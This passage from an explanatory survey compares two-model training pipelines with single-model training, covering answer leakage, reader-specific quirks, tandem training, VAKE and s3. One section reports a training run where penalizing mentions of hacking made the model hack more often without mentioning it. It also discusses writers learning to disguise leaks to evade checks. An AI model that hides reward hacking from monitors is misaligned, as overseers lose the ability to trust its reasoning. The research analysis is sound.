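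So the same text can work as an answer sheet or as a hint, depending on whether its reader can reason before answering. For hard mathematics, a pipeline whose answerer must reply immediately will mainly reward texts that contain the answer. If the answerer can reason first, the pipeline will also reward texts that make a good start on the problem. The 88.1% figure calls for some caution because it includes successes on problems that the readers could solve without help.

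On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose solutions have many parts, 40.1% of first successes by readers that answered at once came before the full solution had appeared in the text. These early successes are weak evidence of reasoning, because on average 82.8% of the parts were already there. A search for the complete answer misses these partial results. Readers that could continue reasoning had seen only 37.7% of the parts at their first success.

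Results differed on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where 64.4% of first successes by readers that answered immediately came before the text stated the answer. Cheng and colleagues attribute this largely to the readers' prior knowledge. Testing the readers on the question alone would have shown the same thing.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used a similar method in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* to compare reasoning models by how much their reasoning helps weaker models. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. For the problems that all 12 models had solved, two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, tried to finish the reasoning from many cut-off points. A reasoning model's score is the small models' average accuracy over all cut-off points, so reasoning that helps early scores higher than reasoning that helps only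 at the end.

The most accurate models were often not the most helpful. Among the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B ranked first in accuracy but eleventh in helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in helpfulness. The correlation between the two measures was −0.39. A two-model pipeline that rewards only correct answers therefore does little to train a model to write text that others can use.

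Leaked answers could have distorted this ranking, since a model that states its answer early would help the small models at nearly every cut-off point. Roytburg and colleagues therefore removed all portions in which the correct answer had already appeared and ranked the models again. The correlation between the old and new rankings ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, averaging 0.84, so leaks do not explain most of the order. They could still explain much of the scores themselves, since removing them could lower all 12 scores by 20 points without changing the ranking. The remaining portions may also contain partial results like those in the logic puzzles.

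### A simulated user that reveals too much

The answer can also leak from a source other than the writer. In *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data*, Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask clarifying questions about database requests. A request such as "list the top earners" leaves open how many people to list and what counts as earnings. The model asks about these details, a simulated user replies, and a fixed model turns the request and the conversation into a database query. A program then runs the query and checks the result.

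Here the asker is the writer and the fixed model is the answerer. The intermediate text is a conversation, and the simulated user writes half of it. If that user is a language model with access to the reference query, it may quote details that no real user would know. An asker rewarded for correct queries could learn to draw out those details.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues measure this leakage as the drop in correct queries when they keep the asker the same but replace the simulated user's replies with ones that give only the clarifications the asker's questions call for. This comparison isn't in the table above because it changes the source of the text rather than what the answerer reads.

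Letting the language model that wrote the replies read the reference query raised measured leakage by up to 7.1 points. The statistical interval for the increase excluded zero in 6 of 10 combinations of data set and simulated user.

It is much less certain whether the reward matters. One asker was rewarded for a correct final query, and another for the quality of its questions, measured as the harmonic mean of the share of questions that clarified something new and the share of ambiguities it resolved. An asker that needs four questions to resolve both ambiguities in a request scores 0.5 and 1 on these measures, for a reward of 0.67. The question-quality reward doesn't depend on the answerer, so the asker gains nothing from a reply that gives away part of the query.

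As one might expect, the asker rewarded for correct queries had higher leakage in 9 of 10 combinations. But only one interval excluded zero, and the comparison that Ghoroghchian and colleagues had chosen in advance showed no clear difference. If the 10 combinations were independent, 9 or more in the expected direction would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, but they are far from independent because all compare the same two trained models and each data set appears twice.

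Each reward had only one training run, and the two runs had unequal budgets. One asker also practiced with a language model as the simulated user, while the other practiced with a program that gave scripted replies. Even a clear difference in leakage would therefore not have shown that the reward caused it. The study offers good reasons to keep the reference away from whatever produces the text, but no firm evidence that a reward for final answers makes leakage worse.

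### Text that suits only one answerer

A pipeline's reward comes from one answerer, so training reinforces any wording or formatting that makes this model more likely to answer correctly, even if it means nothing to another reader. For example, if the answerer tends to give more weight to numbers in bold type, the writer may learn to put everything in bold.

Keeping the answerer's weights fixed limits this kind of leak. Suppose the writer began its texts with "clearly" when the answer is A and "evidently" when it is B. A fixed answerer can't learn this code, so the code earns no reward unless the answerer already associates those words with those letters. If both models train, they could settle on such a code together. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) raises this possibility and suggests additional constraints to prevent it.

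The test for quirks is to give the same texts to a new answerer and measure how much of the gain remains. The trained idea writer of Labiad and colleagues produced a gain of 20 points with the answerer used in training and 8 with Llama-3.3-70B. Quirks may account for some of the difference, but the writer may also have learned which kinds of ideas its own answerer could carry out, which is a useful skill. The test can't distinguish these explanations. It can also miss a quirk that both answerers share, so a new answerer from a different model family is more informative than a larger one from the same family.

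Untrained reasoning seems about equally helpful to different reader models. Roytburg and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the rankings they got with Phi-3-Mini and with Llama-3.2-1B. But no one had optimized the reasoning for either model, and a reader's quirks are a danger mainly after optimization.

The clarification study may contain an example of a quirk. In one test, Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave the asker a request from an unrelated task, then measured how many of the actual task's ambiguities the simulated user counted as resolved. The asker had no information about the actual task, so it should have received little credit. On one data set, the figure was 9.9 points with Qwen3-14B as the simulated user and 70.9 with Gemma-3-27B, which apparently gave credit for almost any question.

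After the asker trained with the question-quality reward, the undeserved credit from Gemma rose by a further 11.0 points on this data set, compared with 3.7 points from the scripted user. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that the asker had learned phrasings that Gemma credits regardless of the task. The asker had never trained with Gemma, so it must have learned them for some other reason. Training with Gemma as the source of the reward would presumably have reinforced them much more.

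### Sharing the writing with a weaker model

A new answerer can reveal a quirk only after training. *Tandem training* tries to prevent the problem by making the model in training share its text with a weaker, frozen model. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply it to competition mathematics. They call the model in training the senior and the frozen one the junior. One attempt works as follows:

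1. Both models receive the problem.
2. At each new word, a fair coin decides which model writes next. Both models read everything written so far.
3. A program checks the final answer, and the attempt earns 1 or 0.
4. GRPO updates the senior, using only the tokens that the senior wrote.

This setup addresses the same problem, but it isn't a two-model pipeline as defined here, because both models contribute to one solution and either can write the answer. The senior earns a reward only if the junior can continue the argument from the middle of a sentence. Shorthand that only the senior can interpret would often cause the junior to make mistakes, and then neither would get the reward. In simpler experiments, *Tandem Training for Language Models* found that such handoffs quickly suppressed jargon, while the senior remained more accurate than the junior.

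Switching between the models at word boundaries avoids another reward shortcut. If they switched only at the end of a sentence, the senior model could keep control by writing one endless sentence, and training would become ordinary single-model training. The senior can hardly avoid starting new words without ruining its text. Switching after every token instead would break up words.

Jiao and colleagues started both models from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and compared the tandem-trained senior with a model trained by ordinary GRPO. The two performed about equally well alone. The researchers then had each one alternate with the junior after every reasoning step, a different schedule from the one used in training. With four attempts per problem, the GRPO model kept 94.3% of its solo score and the senior kept 99.8%. The difference was largest on AIME, where the senior and junior together scored 6.6 points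 higher than the GRPO model and junior with eight attempts.

The tandem model's reasoning was also slightly easier for the junior to predict, with an average loss of 0.118 per token compared with 0.129 for the GRPO model, though there was no difference on AIME. The effect does not seem to come from staying close to the junior alone, because Jiao and colleagues did not get the same combination of accuracy and compatibility when they trained a model with GRPO and an explicit penalty for departing from the junior.

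As they point out, a successful handoff doesn't prove that the junior understood the senior, because the junior may have corrected a mistake or worked out part of the problem itself. The junior is also a copy of the model the senior was trained from, so it already shares most of the senior's habits. Using a model from another family or a person as the reader would be a harder test.

Tandem training does not prevent leaked answers. A senior model that states the right answer in its first sentence makes the junior model's job very easy. This is harmless in tandem training because the senior is supposed to solve the problem, but a hint writer trained the same way would need a separate check for leaks.

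### Penalties that hide a behavior

Developers usually respond to a shortcut by penalizing it, but this can also teach a model to hide the shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a single-model run in which training put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the hacking itself did not decline. Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

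If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone judging the run by the words in the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

The run was small and not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible during training. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that second run, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in the first.

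Leak penalties in two-model pipelines create a similar incentive, because the writer can avoid them by leaking the answer in ways the check misses. Suppose 20% of a writer's texts leak the answer and the check detects 90% of these leaks, so the measured leak rate is 18%. After training with a penalty, 15% of the texts still leak, but the check detects only a fifth of them because most leak in forms it rarely recognizes. The measured rate has fallen by more than 80%, to 3%, while the real rate has fallen by a quarter.

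How easily a writer can learn to disguise leaks depends on the check. If the check only searches for the answer string, the writer can stumble on a disguised form and earn the full reward. ReQueR's perplexity penalty is harder to evade, but a leak would still get through if the answerer could decode it and the judge model couldn't. There is no documented case of a writer learning to disguise its leaks in the pipelines covered here, but their developers have mostly not looked for one.

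Reading the writer's private reasoning may not be a reliable way to detect leaks, because a leak penalty on the intermediate text might also remove the evidence from the reasoning. Some writers, including ReQueR's, reason before they produce their text, and a plan to give away the answer might appear there. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that, in its toy environments, penalizing mentions of a form of cheating in the final output also removed them from the reasoning, even though the penalty did not apply to the reasoning.

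Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, in a passage of the safety report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. A pipeline with a leak penalty can't follow this rule completely, because the penalty trains the writer on a monitor's output. Its developers can still keep a second, different kind of check out of training, such as a text-alone test or an audit by hand, and compare the leak rates from the two checks as training goes on. If the rate falls on the check used for the penalty but not on the other, the writer is probably learning to evade the first check.

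## What two models gain over single-model training

Even a pipeline without leaks or other shortcuts can be a poor choice, because a developer could instead train one model to answer directly. Most published comparisons favor the pipeline, but nearly all of them also change something other than the number of models.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A comparison between a two-model pipeline and single-model training should give both the same examples and the same compute. This is hard because each training step of the pipeline also has to run the answerer, so the pipeline either uses more compute for the same number of steps or gets through fewer examples with the same compute.

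The pipeline and the single-model baseline should also have access to the same models at test time and make the same number of calls. A pipeline makes at least two calls per question. A single model could use a second call to check its first answer, and with many calls it could take a majority vote over its answers.

An untrained second model can account for much of a two-model pipeline's gain, so the choice of models at test time can matter more than the training. RAPID gained more from adding its untrained answerer than from single-model training. Researchers therefore need to compare the trained writer with an untrained one in the same pipeline to find out what the two-model reward adds.

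An untrained writer can also lower accuracy. In one test in *How to Train Your Advisor*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini drafts a tax calculation, an advisor model comments on the draft, and GPT-4.1 mini revises it. Accuracy was 64.8% without advice, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. Training the advisor raised the pipeline's accuracy by 24.8 points, but the gain that matters to a user is the 12.0 points over GPT-4.1 mini alone. The test set has only 25 questions, so that gain amounts to three questions.

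The baseline also has to be strong. In GuidedSampling, one untrained model suggests ideas and another uses them to attempt the problem. The original comparison restricted repeated sampling to the model's most probable tokens, so its attempts varied little. When Labiad and colleagues reran both methods with looser settings, GuidedSampling did worse than plain repeated sampling in 24 of 25 combinations of model sizes, by up to 2.2 points.

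### Training the answerer itself

A developer who has the answerer's weights can train the answerer directly instead of training an advisor. *How to Train Your Advisor* compares the two approaches in a small experiment on translating from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. The score measures how closely the translation's characters match a reference. Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.2 without training or advice, 39.0 with advice from a trained 3-billion-parameter model, and 42.4 after being trained itself with reinforcement learning.

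Both methods used the same answerer, the same data and 20 passes through that data. The pipeline had an extra model and an extra call at test time, but single-model training could adjust more than twice as many weights. Training the advisor produced about 70% of the improvement that single-model training did. That is a good result when the answerer's weights can't be trained, but otherwise it is better to train the answerer directly.

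Labiad and colleagues also trained the writer to answer directly, and this solver beat their pipeline with one attempt per problem but not with 128. The models at test time were very unequal, and the choice of problems put the 32-billion-parameter answerer at a disadvantage because it had already failed all of them. Llama-3.3-70B, which wasn't used to select the problems, solved 6.2% of them in one attempt without hints, compared with 0.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Labiad and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning on the larger model because their method is meant for answerers that developers can't train.

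### VAKE: facts added for a frozen answerer

VAKE gives a cleaner comparison because its writer and answerer start as the same model. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed it in *From Storage to Access* for questions that require combining several facts. They argue that a language model often fails to recall facts it has stored, and that a writer can learn to help it recall them.

Each question comes with up to ten retrieved facts in the form of triples, such as (film, directed by, person). In the first stage of training, one round works as follows:

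1. The writer reads the question and the retrieved facts, and adds facts from memory in the same form.
2. A frozen, untrained copy of the starting model reads the question with both sets of facts and answers.
3. The reward is 0.6 for an exact match with the reference answer plus 0.4 times a word-overlap score, with a small bonus for correct formatting and a penalty of 1 for malformed output.

GRPO then updates the writer. In a second stage, GRPO trains the same model to reason and answer without a frozen answerer. Ying and colleagues used about 14,000 questions and 500 steps per run. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B on three question sets. A language model judged whether each answer matched the reference.

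| Model and how it answers | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, directly | 27.2 | 32.7 | 13.4 | 24.4 |
| GRPO, directly | 32.5 | 35.4 | 16.2 | 28.0 |
| VAKE's first stage, frozen answerer reads the added facts | 33.1 | 40.9 | 20.0 | 31.3 |
| VAKE's first stage, writer answers directly | 28.5 | 37.2 | 16.4 | 27.4 |
| GRPO, after reasoning | 33.5 | 31.9 | 15.8 | 27.1 |
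| VAKE's two stages, after reasoning | 35.5 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 33.1 |

With the added facts, the pipeline leads GRPO by 3.3 points on average. When the writer answers directly, without adding facts, the average lead disappears. The writer stays slightly ahead of GRPO on HotpotQA and MuSiQue but falls 4 points behind on 2Wiki. It still beats the untrained model by about 3 points, even though it was never trained to answer questions. However, most of what it learned helps only if it writes the facts first.

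On 2Wiki, the pipeline beats GRPO only when the writer is trained. With an untrained writer, it scored 27.6, barely above the 27.2 that the untrained model gets alone. With a trained writer, it scored 33.1. However, the pipeline's lead over GRPO is smallest on 2Wiki, at 0.6 points, so the same control would be more informative on HotpotQA, where the lead is 5.5 points.

The extra writing at test time may explain more. Self-Ask, a method that prompts a model to pose and answer follow-up questions, averaged 28.9 without any training, which is above GRPO with direct answers and 2.4 points below the pipeline. Ying and colleagues did not train the closest single-model counterpart, a model that writes facts in the same form and then gives the answer itself.

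### Whether the added facts contain the answer

Suppose the question is where a film's director was born, and retrieval supplies the director's name. The missing fact is (director, born in, city), and the city is the answer. Ying and colleagues remove every retrieved fact that contains the reference answer, so the answerer can get the answer only from the writer's facts or its own memory. A writer that supplies the missing fact will therefore often include the answer. The paper's main text doesn't report how often this happens.

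This wouldn't be cheating, because the writer isn't given the reference answer and has to recall it, but the second model would then only be copying.

Two of Ying and colleagues' analyses are consistent with this. In one, GPT-4o classified 91% of the facts added by the 7-billion-parameter writer as not derivable from the retrieved ones. In the other, the researchers took correct facts that this writer had added, hid the last item of each and had several models fill it in. The trained writer got 35.2% right, while untrained models of up to 72 billion parameters stayed below 27%. The researchers take this as evidence that training improved access to stored knowledge. However, the comparison favors the writer because it had generated the facts itself.

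A program could count how often the added facts contain the reference answer, and how often the answerer is right when they don't. If the improvement over GRPO came mostly from questions where the facts contain the answer, the frozen answerer would be contributing little more than a reward.

### VAKE's second stage

After both training stages, VAKE reasons and answers as a single model. It scores 6 points higher than GRPO, and the test conditions are fair because each method uses one model and one call. The training conditions are less fair, because VAKE apparently had its first stage in addition to the training GRPO received. Ying and colleagues describe the GRPO baseline as having the same training budget, but its scores with reasoning are identical to those in their ablation for VAKE without the first stage. The right comparison would be a GRPO run as long as both VAKE stages combined.

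The GRPO baseline also looks weak on HotpotQA. With reasoning, it scored 31.9 after training, compared with 33.2 for the untrained model. HotpotQA accounts for nearly two-thirds of VAKE's average lead. With Qwen3-8B, where GRPO did improve HotpotQA scores, VAKE's average lead is only about 2 points (34.5 against 32.3).

After the second stage, the model hardly needs the added facts. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 33.2 with added facts and reasoning, and 33.1 with reasoning alone. On four collections it had not trained on, it did better without the added facts (38.9 against 35.5). VAKE's pipeline therefore seems most useful as preparation for single-model training. But RECITE, an untrained prompting method that has the model recite relevant knowledge before answering, scored nearly as well on the new collections (38.2).

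### Answering from the reasoning alone

VAKE's frozen answerer can see the question and may know the answer, so it doesn't have to use the writer's text. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by having the model read a question, write a short piece of reasoning, and then answer without seeing the question again. The method is called "Markovian" because the answer depends only on the reasoning text, just as the next step in a Markov process depends only on the current state.

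This isn't a two-model pipeline with a fixed answerer. One network, Llama 3.1 8B in the main experiments, writes the reasoning and predicts the answer, and training changes it in both roles. A frozen copy of the original model supplies only a point of comparison. For a question with reference answer y*, the reward for reasoning z is

R = log P(y* | z) − log P₀(y* | z₀),

where P is the model in training, P₀ is the frozen copy and z₀ is reasoning that the frozen copy wrote for the same question. The reward is positive if the correct answer is more probable after the new reasoning than it was originally.

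Unlike the reward from a fixed answerer, this one depends on the weights in training, so the gradient has a second part:

∇J = the average of R · ∇ log π(z | q) + ∇R.

The first part makes useful reasoning more likely, and the second makes the model better at using its own reasoning. Removing the second part lowered average accuracy from 66.6% to 62.0% but raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 57.1% to 62.2%. The first part still changes the shared weights in this ablation, so the answering role isn't fixed.

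The table compares this training with a version that differs only in being able to see the question when it answers.

| Test | Before training | Reasoning alone | Question and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (science, multiple choice) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
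| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Average | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 |

Hiding the question lowers the average score by 3.6 points. Most of that drop comes from MMLU, and the average drop on the other four tests is 1.2 points. MMLU may be hard for this method because its answers are letters, which mean little to a reader that can't see the options unless the reasoning repeats them or names the letter, and the reasoning is limited to 150 tokens.

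The large improvements over the untrained model are weaker evidence of better reasoning than they seem. The untrained model scored 21.4% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was struggling with the format. On GSM8K, the model is limited to 100 tokens. In one of Viteri and colleagues' examples, the question is how much heavier a 120-pound frog is than one a tenth of its weight. The untrained model explains the problem at length and stops after setting up the equation 10x = 120. The trained model divides, subtracts and answers 108. Part of the rise in GSM8K accuracy from 19.6% to 57.1% therefore probably comes from learning to reach the answer within the limit.

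### What corrupting the reasoning reveals

If a model relies on its reasoning, damaging that reasoning should make its answers worse. Viteri and colleagues deleted random tokens, cut text from either end, and replaced digits or other characters, damaging between 20% and 100% of the reasoning. They then compared how much performance dropped with and without access to the question.

Averaged over all kinds of damage, the model without access to the question lost more accuracy than the model with access. The difference was 25.0 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. In a separate test, which involved continuing Wikipedia articles, the gap between the models grew steadily with the amount of damage.

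Some of this follows from the design, because if the program deletes all the reasoning, one model has no information left to use, while the other still has the question. The results are more useful as a measure of how much an ordinary model can do without its reasoning. It can do a lot on science questions, since it can often recall the answer from the question alone.

Adding fifteen numbers is the exception. The model that could see the question lost 1.5 points more accuracy than the one that couldn't, and replacing 20% of the characters eliminated about half of both models' correct answers. Seeing the numbers apparently doesn't help a model that can't add them all in one step, so it relies on the running totals in its reasoning without being forced to.

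These tests show that the answer depends on the text, but they can't show that the text describes how the model found it. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification that happens to be correct. They think the length limit and the penalty for drifting from the original model make this unlikely.

They also gave Llama's reasoning to other models. As Llama's training went on, its reasoning led Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and even GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, to assign higher probability to the correct GSM8K answers. This is good evidence that the reasoning is ordinary text, because GPT-2 would be unlikely to decipher a hidden code. It is weaker evidence that the steps are useful, because reasoning like the frog example ends with the answer, which GPT-2 only has to copy.

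### s3: search for a fixed answerer

Search allows a more practical comparison, because developers already train models to search and answer in one process. Search-R1, for example, learned from about 170,000 questions, with a reward for answers that exactly match the reference. *s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a 7-billion-parameter model only to search and leaves the answering to a fixed model.

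The search begins with the original question. In each round, the searcher reads the results, keeps up to three documents, and either stops or writes another query. The answerer then receives the question and the kept documents. Because the searcher passes on only existing documents, it can't add an answer it has worked out itself, though it is supposed to choose documents that contain the answer.

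The reward is the answerer's accuracy with these documents minus its accuracy with the top three results for the original question. Jiang and colleagues train only on questions the answerer gets wrong with those three results, so the reward is just whether the answer is right. During training, the answerer is Qwen2.5-14B, and an answer counts as right if it contains the reference answer or if a language model classifies it as doing so.

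The table shows average accuracy over six collections of general questions. In each row, the same fixed model answers from documents found in three ways.

| Answerer | Top three results | Search-R1's documents | s3's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.5 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.6 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51.1 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

Search-R1 scores 52.7 when it answers questions itself, as it was trained to. A system that pairs s3 with a fixed Qwen2.5-7B scores 3.4 points higher. Of that lead, 1.3 points come from giving Search-R1's documents to the fixed model, and the other 2.1 come from s3's better documents. With stronger answerers, s3's documents lead Search-R1's by only 1.1 to 1.2 points, and on MuSiQue, the hardest collection, Search-R1's documents are better for all three answerers.

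Which system appears to be ahead depends on the scoring rule, and each does best on the rule it was rewarded for. On exact match, Search-R1 scores 43.6 and s3 with Qwen2.5-7B only 17.7, mainly because s3's fixed answerer tends to reply in full sentences, which can't match a reference of one or two words, while Search-R1 had learned to give the bare answer. Jiang and colleagues' rule, which s3 trained on, is a better guide to correctness. In a check of 1,000 responses, it recognized 96.4% of the answers that people considered correct, compared with 15.8% for exact match. However, it is lenient with long responses that mention several candidates.

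The reward matters more than the pipeline. When Jiang and colleagues trained s3 with exact match as the reward, the average with Claude 3 Haiku fell from 58.9 to 50.5, slightly below the score from using the top three search results. A fixed answerer can't learn to give short answers, so nearly every attempt earns zero and the searcher has little to learn from. Exact match works for Search-R1 because that model can learn to answer in the expected form. A pipeline with a fixed answerer needs either a more tolerant check or an answerer that already follows the required format.

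The number of documents retrieved also differs. In the main results, s3 retrieves eight documents per search and keeps three, whereas Search-R1 retrieves only three. When s3 also retrieved three, its average with Claude 3 Haiku was 57.9 with three rounds of search and 57.7 with four. Search-R1's documents gave an average of 57.8 with the same model, so s3's lead disappears.

s3 does better on medical questions, although neither system had trained on them. With Claude 3 Haiku answering and a collection of medical texts added to Wikipedia, s3 scored 76.6 and Search-R1's documents 71.8. With Wikipedia alone, the scores were 68.3 and 63.5, and Claude 3 Haiku scored 65.3 without any documents. Search-R1's documents made its answers worse, while s3's made them better. This is stronger evidence for s3's searching than the general questions provide, though the difference in the number of results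 could contribute here as well.

### How little data s3 needed

Jiang and colleagues say in the full title of the s3 paper that a search model doesn't need much data. They trained their searcher on about 2,400 examples, in 20 steps of 120, compared with 170,000 for Search-R1. But they drew those examples from a pool of 70,286 questions, which they had obtained by running the answerer on 169,615 questions and discarding those it could already answer. This filter needed reference answers to all 169,615.

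Training s3 took 114 minutes on five GPUs, compared with 3,780 for Search-R1. Each s3 step took about three times as long (5.7 minutes against 1.8) because the fixed model had to answer every question, but s3 needed only about a hundredth as many steps. The 114 minutes equal exactly 20 steps of 5.7 minutes, so they exclude the time spent on filtering.

The comparison also uses an early checkpoint of one system and the end of a long training run of the other, Search-R1. Search-R1 might have reached most of its final accuracy within a few hundred steps, especially if trained on filtered questions. A fairer test would train both systems on the same filtered questions and plot accuracy against compute.

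### The comparisons side by side

The table lists these results with two from earlier systems, RAPID and RLAD. "Pipeline" means the side of each comparison that trained with a separate writer and answerer.

| Comparison | Equal | Not equal | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAKE's first stage and GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B | Starting model, questions, retrieved facts | Two calls against one, facts written before the answer | Pipeline, 31.3 to 28.0 |
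| VAKE's two stages and GRPO, both with reasoning | One model and one call at test time | VAKE's additional training stage | VAKE, 33.1 to 27.1 |
| Answering without and with the question | Model, data, training settings | Access to the question (one model in both cases) | With the question, 70.2 to 66.6 |
| s3 and Search-R1 answering by itself | Size of the searcher, source of documents | Training data, reward, separate answerer, results per search | s3 by tolerant check, 56.1 to 52.7; Search-R1 by exact match, 43.6 to 17.7 |
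| s3 and Search-R1 with the same answerer | Answerer, size of the searcher, source of documents | Training data, reward, results per search | s3, 56.1 to 54.0 |
| 3B advisor for a 7B answerer, and training the 7B model | Answerer, data, passes through the data | Extra model and call, number of trained weights | Single model, 42.4 to 39.0 |
| 7B idea writer for a 32B answerer, and a 7B solver | Trained model, problems, algorithm | 32B model at test time, training compute | Pipeline in 128 attempts, 39.2 to 24.7; solver in one, 16.3 to 2.2 |
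| RAPID's writer with and without the answerer's reward | Both models and calls at test time | Training compute | With the reward, 53.2 to 50.5 |
| RLAD and DAPO on AIME 2025 | Starting solver | Hint writer at test time, possibly the training schedule | RLAD, which trains both models, 42.5 to 37.9 |

Only the comparison about access to the question changes a single factor, and it involves just one model. Among the others, RAPID's is the best isolated because both sides use the same answerer. None of them gives the single model an equal number of extra calls, which could be used, for instance, to sample several answers and take a vote.

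### Cost

A two-model pipeline runs the larger model without training it, which saves memory. Common optimizers store several extra numbers for each weight they update, so training a model takes several times as much memory as generating text with it. A team that can run a 32-billion-parameter model may therefore be unable to train it.

The time savings are much less certain. When Labiad and colleagues trained their idea writer, running the answerer took up most of the training time. RAPID's steps with an answerer needed more GPU time than ordinary GRPO steps. s3's total time was low only because it stopped after 20 steps.

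With a commercial answerer, each call also costs money. Training on 200 examples for 20 passes with eight texts per example requires 200 × 20 × 8 = 32,000 calls. *How to Train Your Advisor* estimates that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model of the time, such as GPT-5, so it uses smaller models as answerers in training.

At test time, the second call adds delay and expense to every question. The idea writer's list adds almost nothing to the 128 attempts that follow it, but a pipeline that calls two similar models once each comes closer to doubling the total.

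### Changing the answerer

A writer trained with one answerer can often help another, as ReQueR's did. With single-model training, a developer who moves to a new model has to train again. The tax advisor, trained with GPT-4.1 mini, raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%, a larger gain than it gave GPT-4.1 mini. Both figures are imprecise because the test set was small.

How much of the benefit remains depends on how much the advice adds to what the model can already do. The Kalamang advisor raised GPT-4o mini's translation score from 33.1 to 45.8, but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8. GPT-5 could already do most of what the advice helped GPT-4o mini do. GPT-4o mini did not improve significantly with an advisor trained for competition mathematics, presumably because the 7-billion-parameter advisor could add little to its existing ability.

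Advice can also be too specific to the model the advisor was trained with. Another advisor learned how long each of five users wanted their reviews to be, which the prompt never stated. Its advice worked almost perfectly with GPT-4o mini but less well with GPT-5, because it had learned which wording made GPT-4o mini write reviews of the right length.

A fixed answerer also keeps its other abilities, which further training can damage. Two of these advisors, trained for other purposes, left GPT-4o mini's accuracy on mathematics essentially unchanged. In Ying and colleagues' study, however, ordinary GRPO on a single model did little damage, lowering the average over five general tests from 59.1 to 58.6. A longer run might do more harm, but for short runs like this one, preventing forgetting is a weak reason to add a second model.

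### Text that people can check

The intermediate text gives a person something to examine between the input and the answer. A reader can look up each of VAKE's added facts separately, and s3's documents have sources, but a page of free-form advice is harder to verify.

Using two models gives a developer control over what the answerer sees. If the answerer has no access to the image or the documents, whatever it learns about them must come from the other model's text. A developer can then correct one number in a description, run the answerer again and see whether the answer changes. Readable text alone isn't an advantage of using two models, because ordinary reasoning models also write text before they answer.

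That control is weaker when the answerer can answer correctly without the text. VAKE's answerer has the question, the retrieved facts and its own memory, so a correct answer may not depend on the added facts. Viteri and colleagues' corruption tests would work for any of these pipelines, and testing the answerer on the question alone is even simpler. Both tests show whether the answerer used the text, but not why the writer included or omitted a particular fact.
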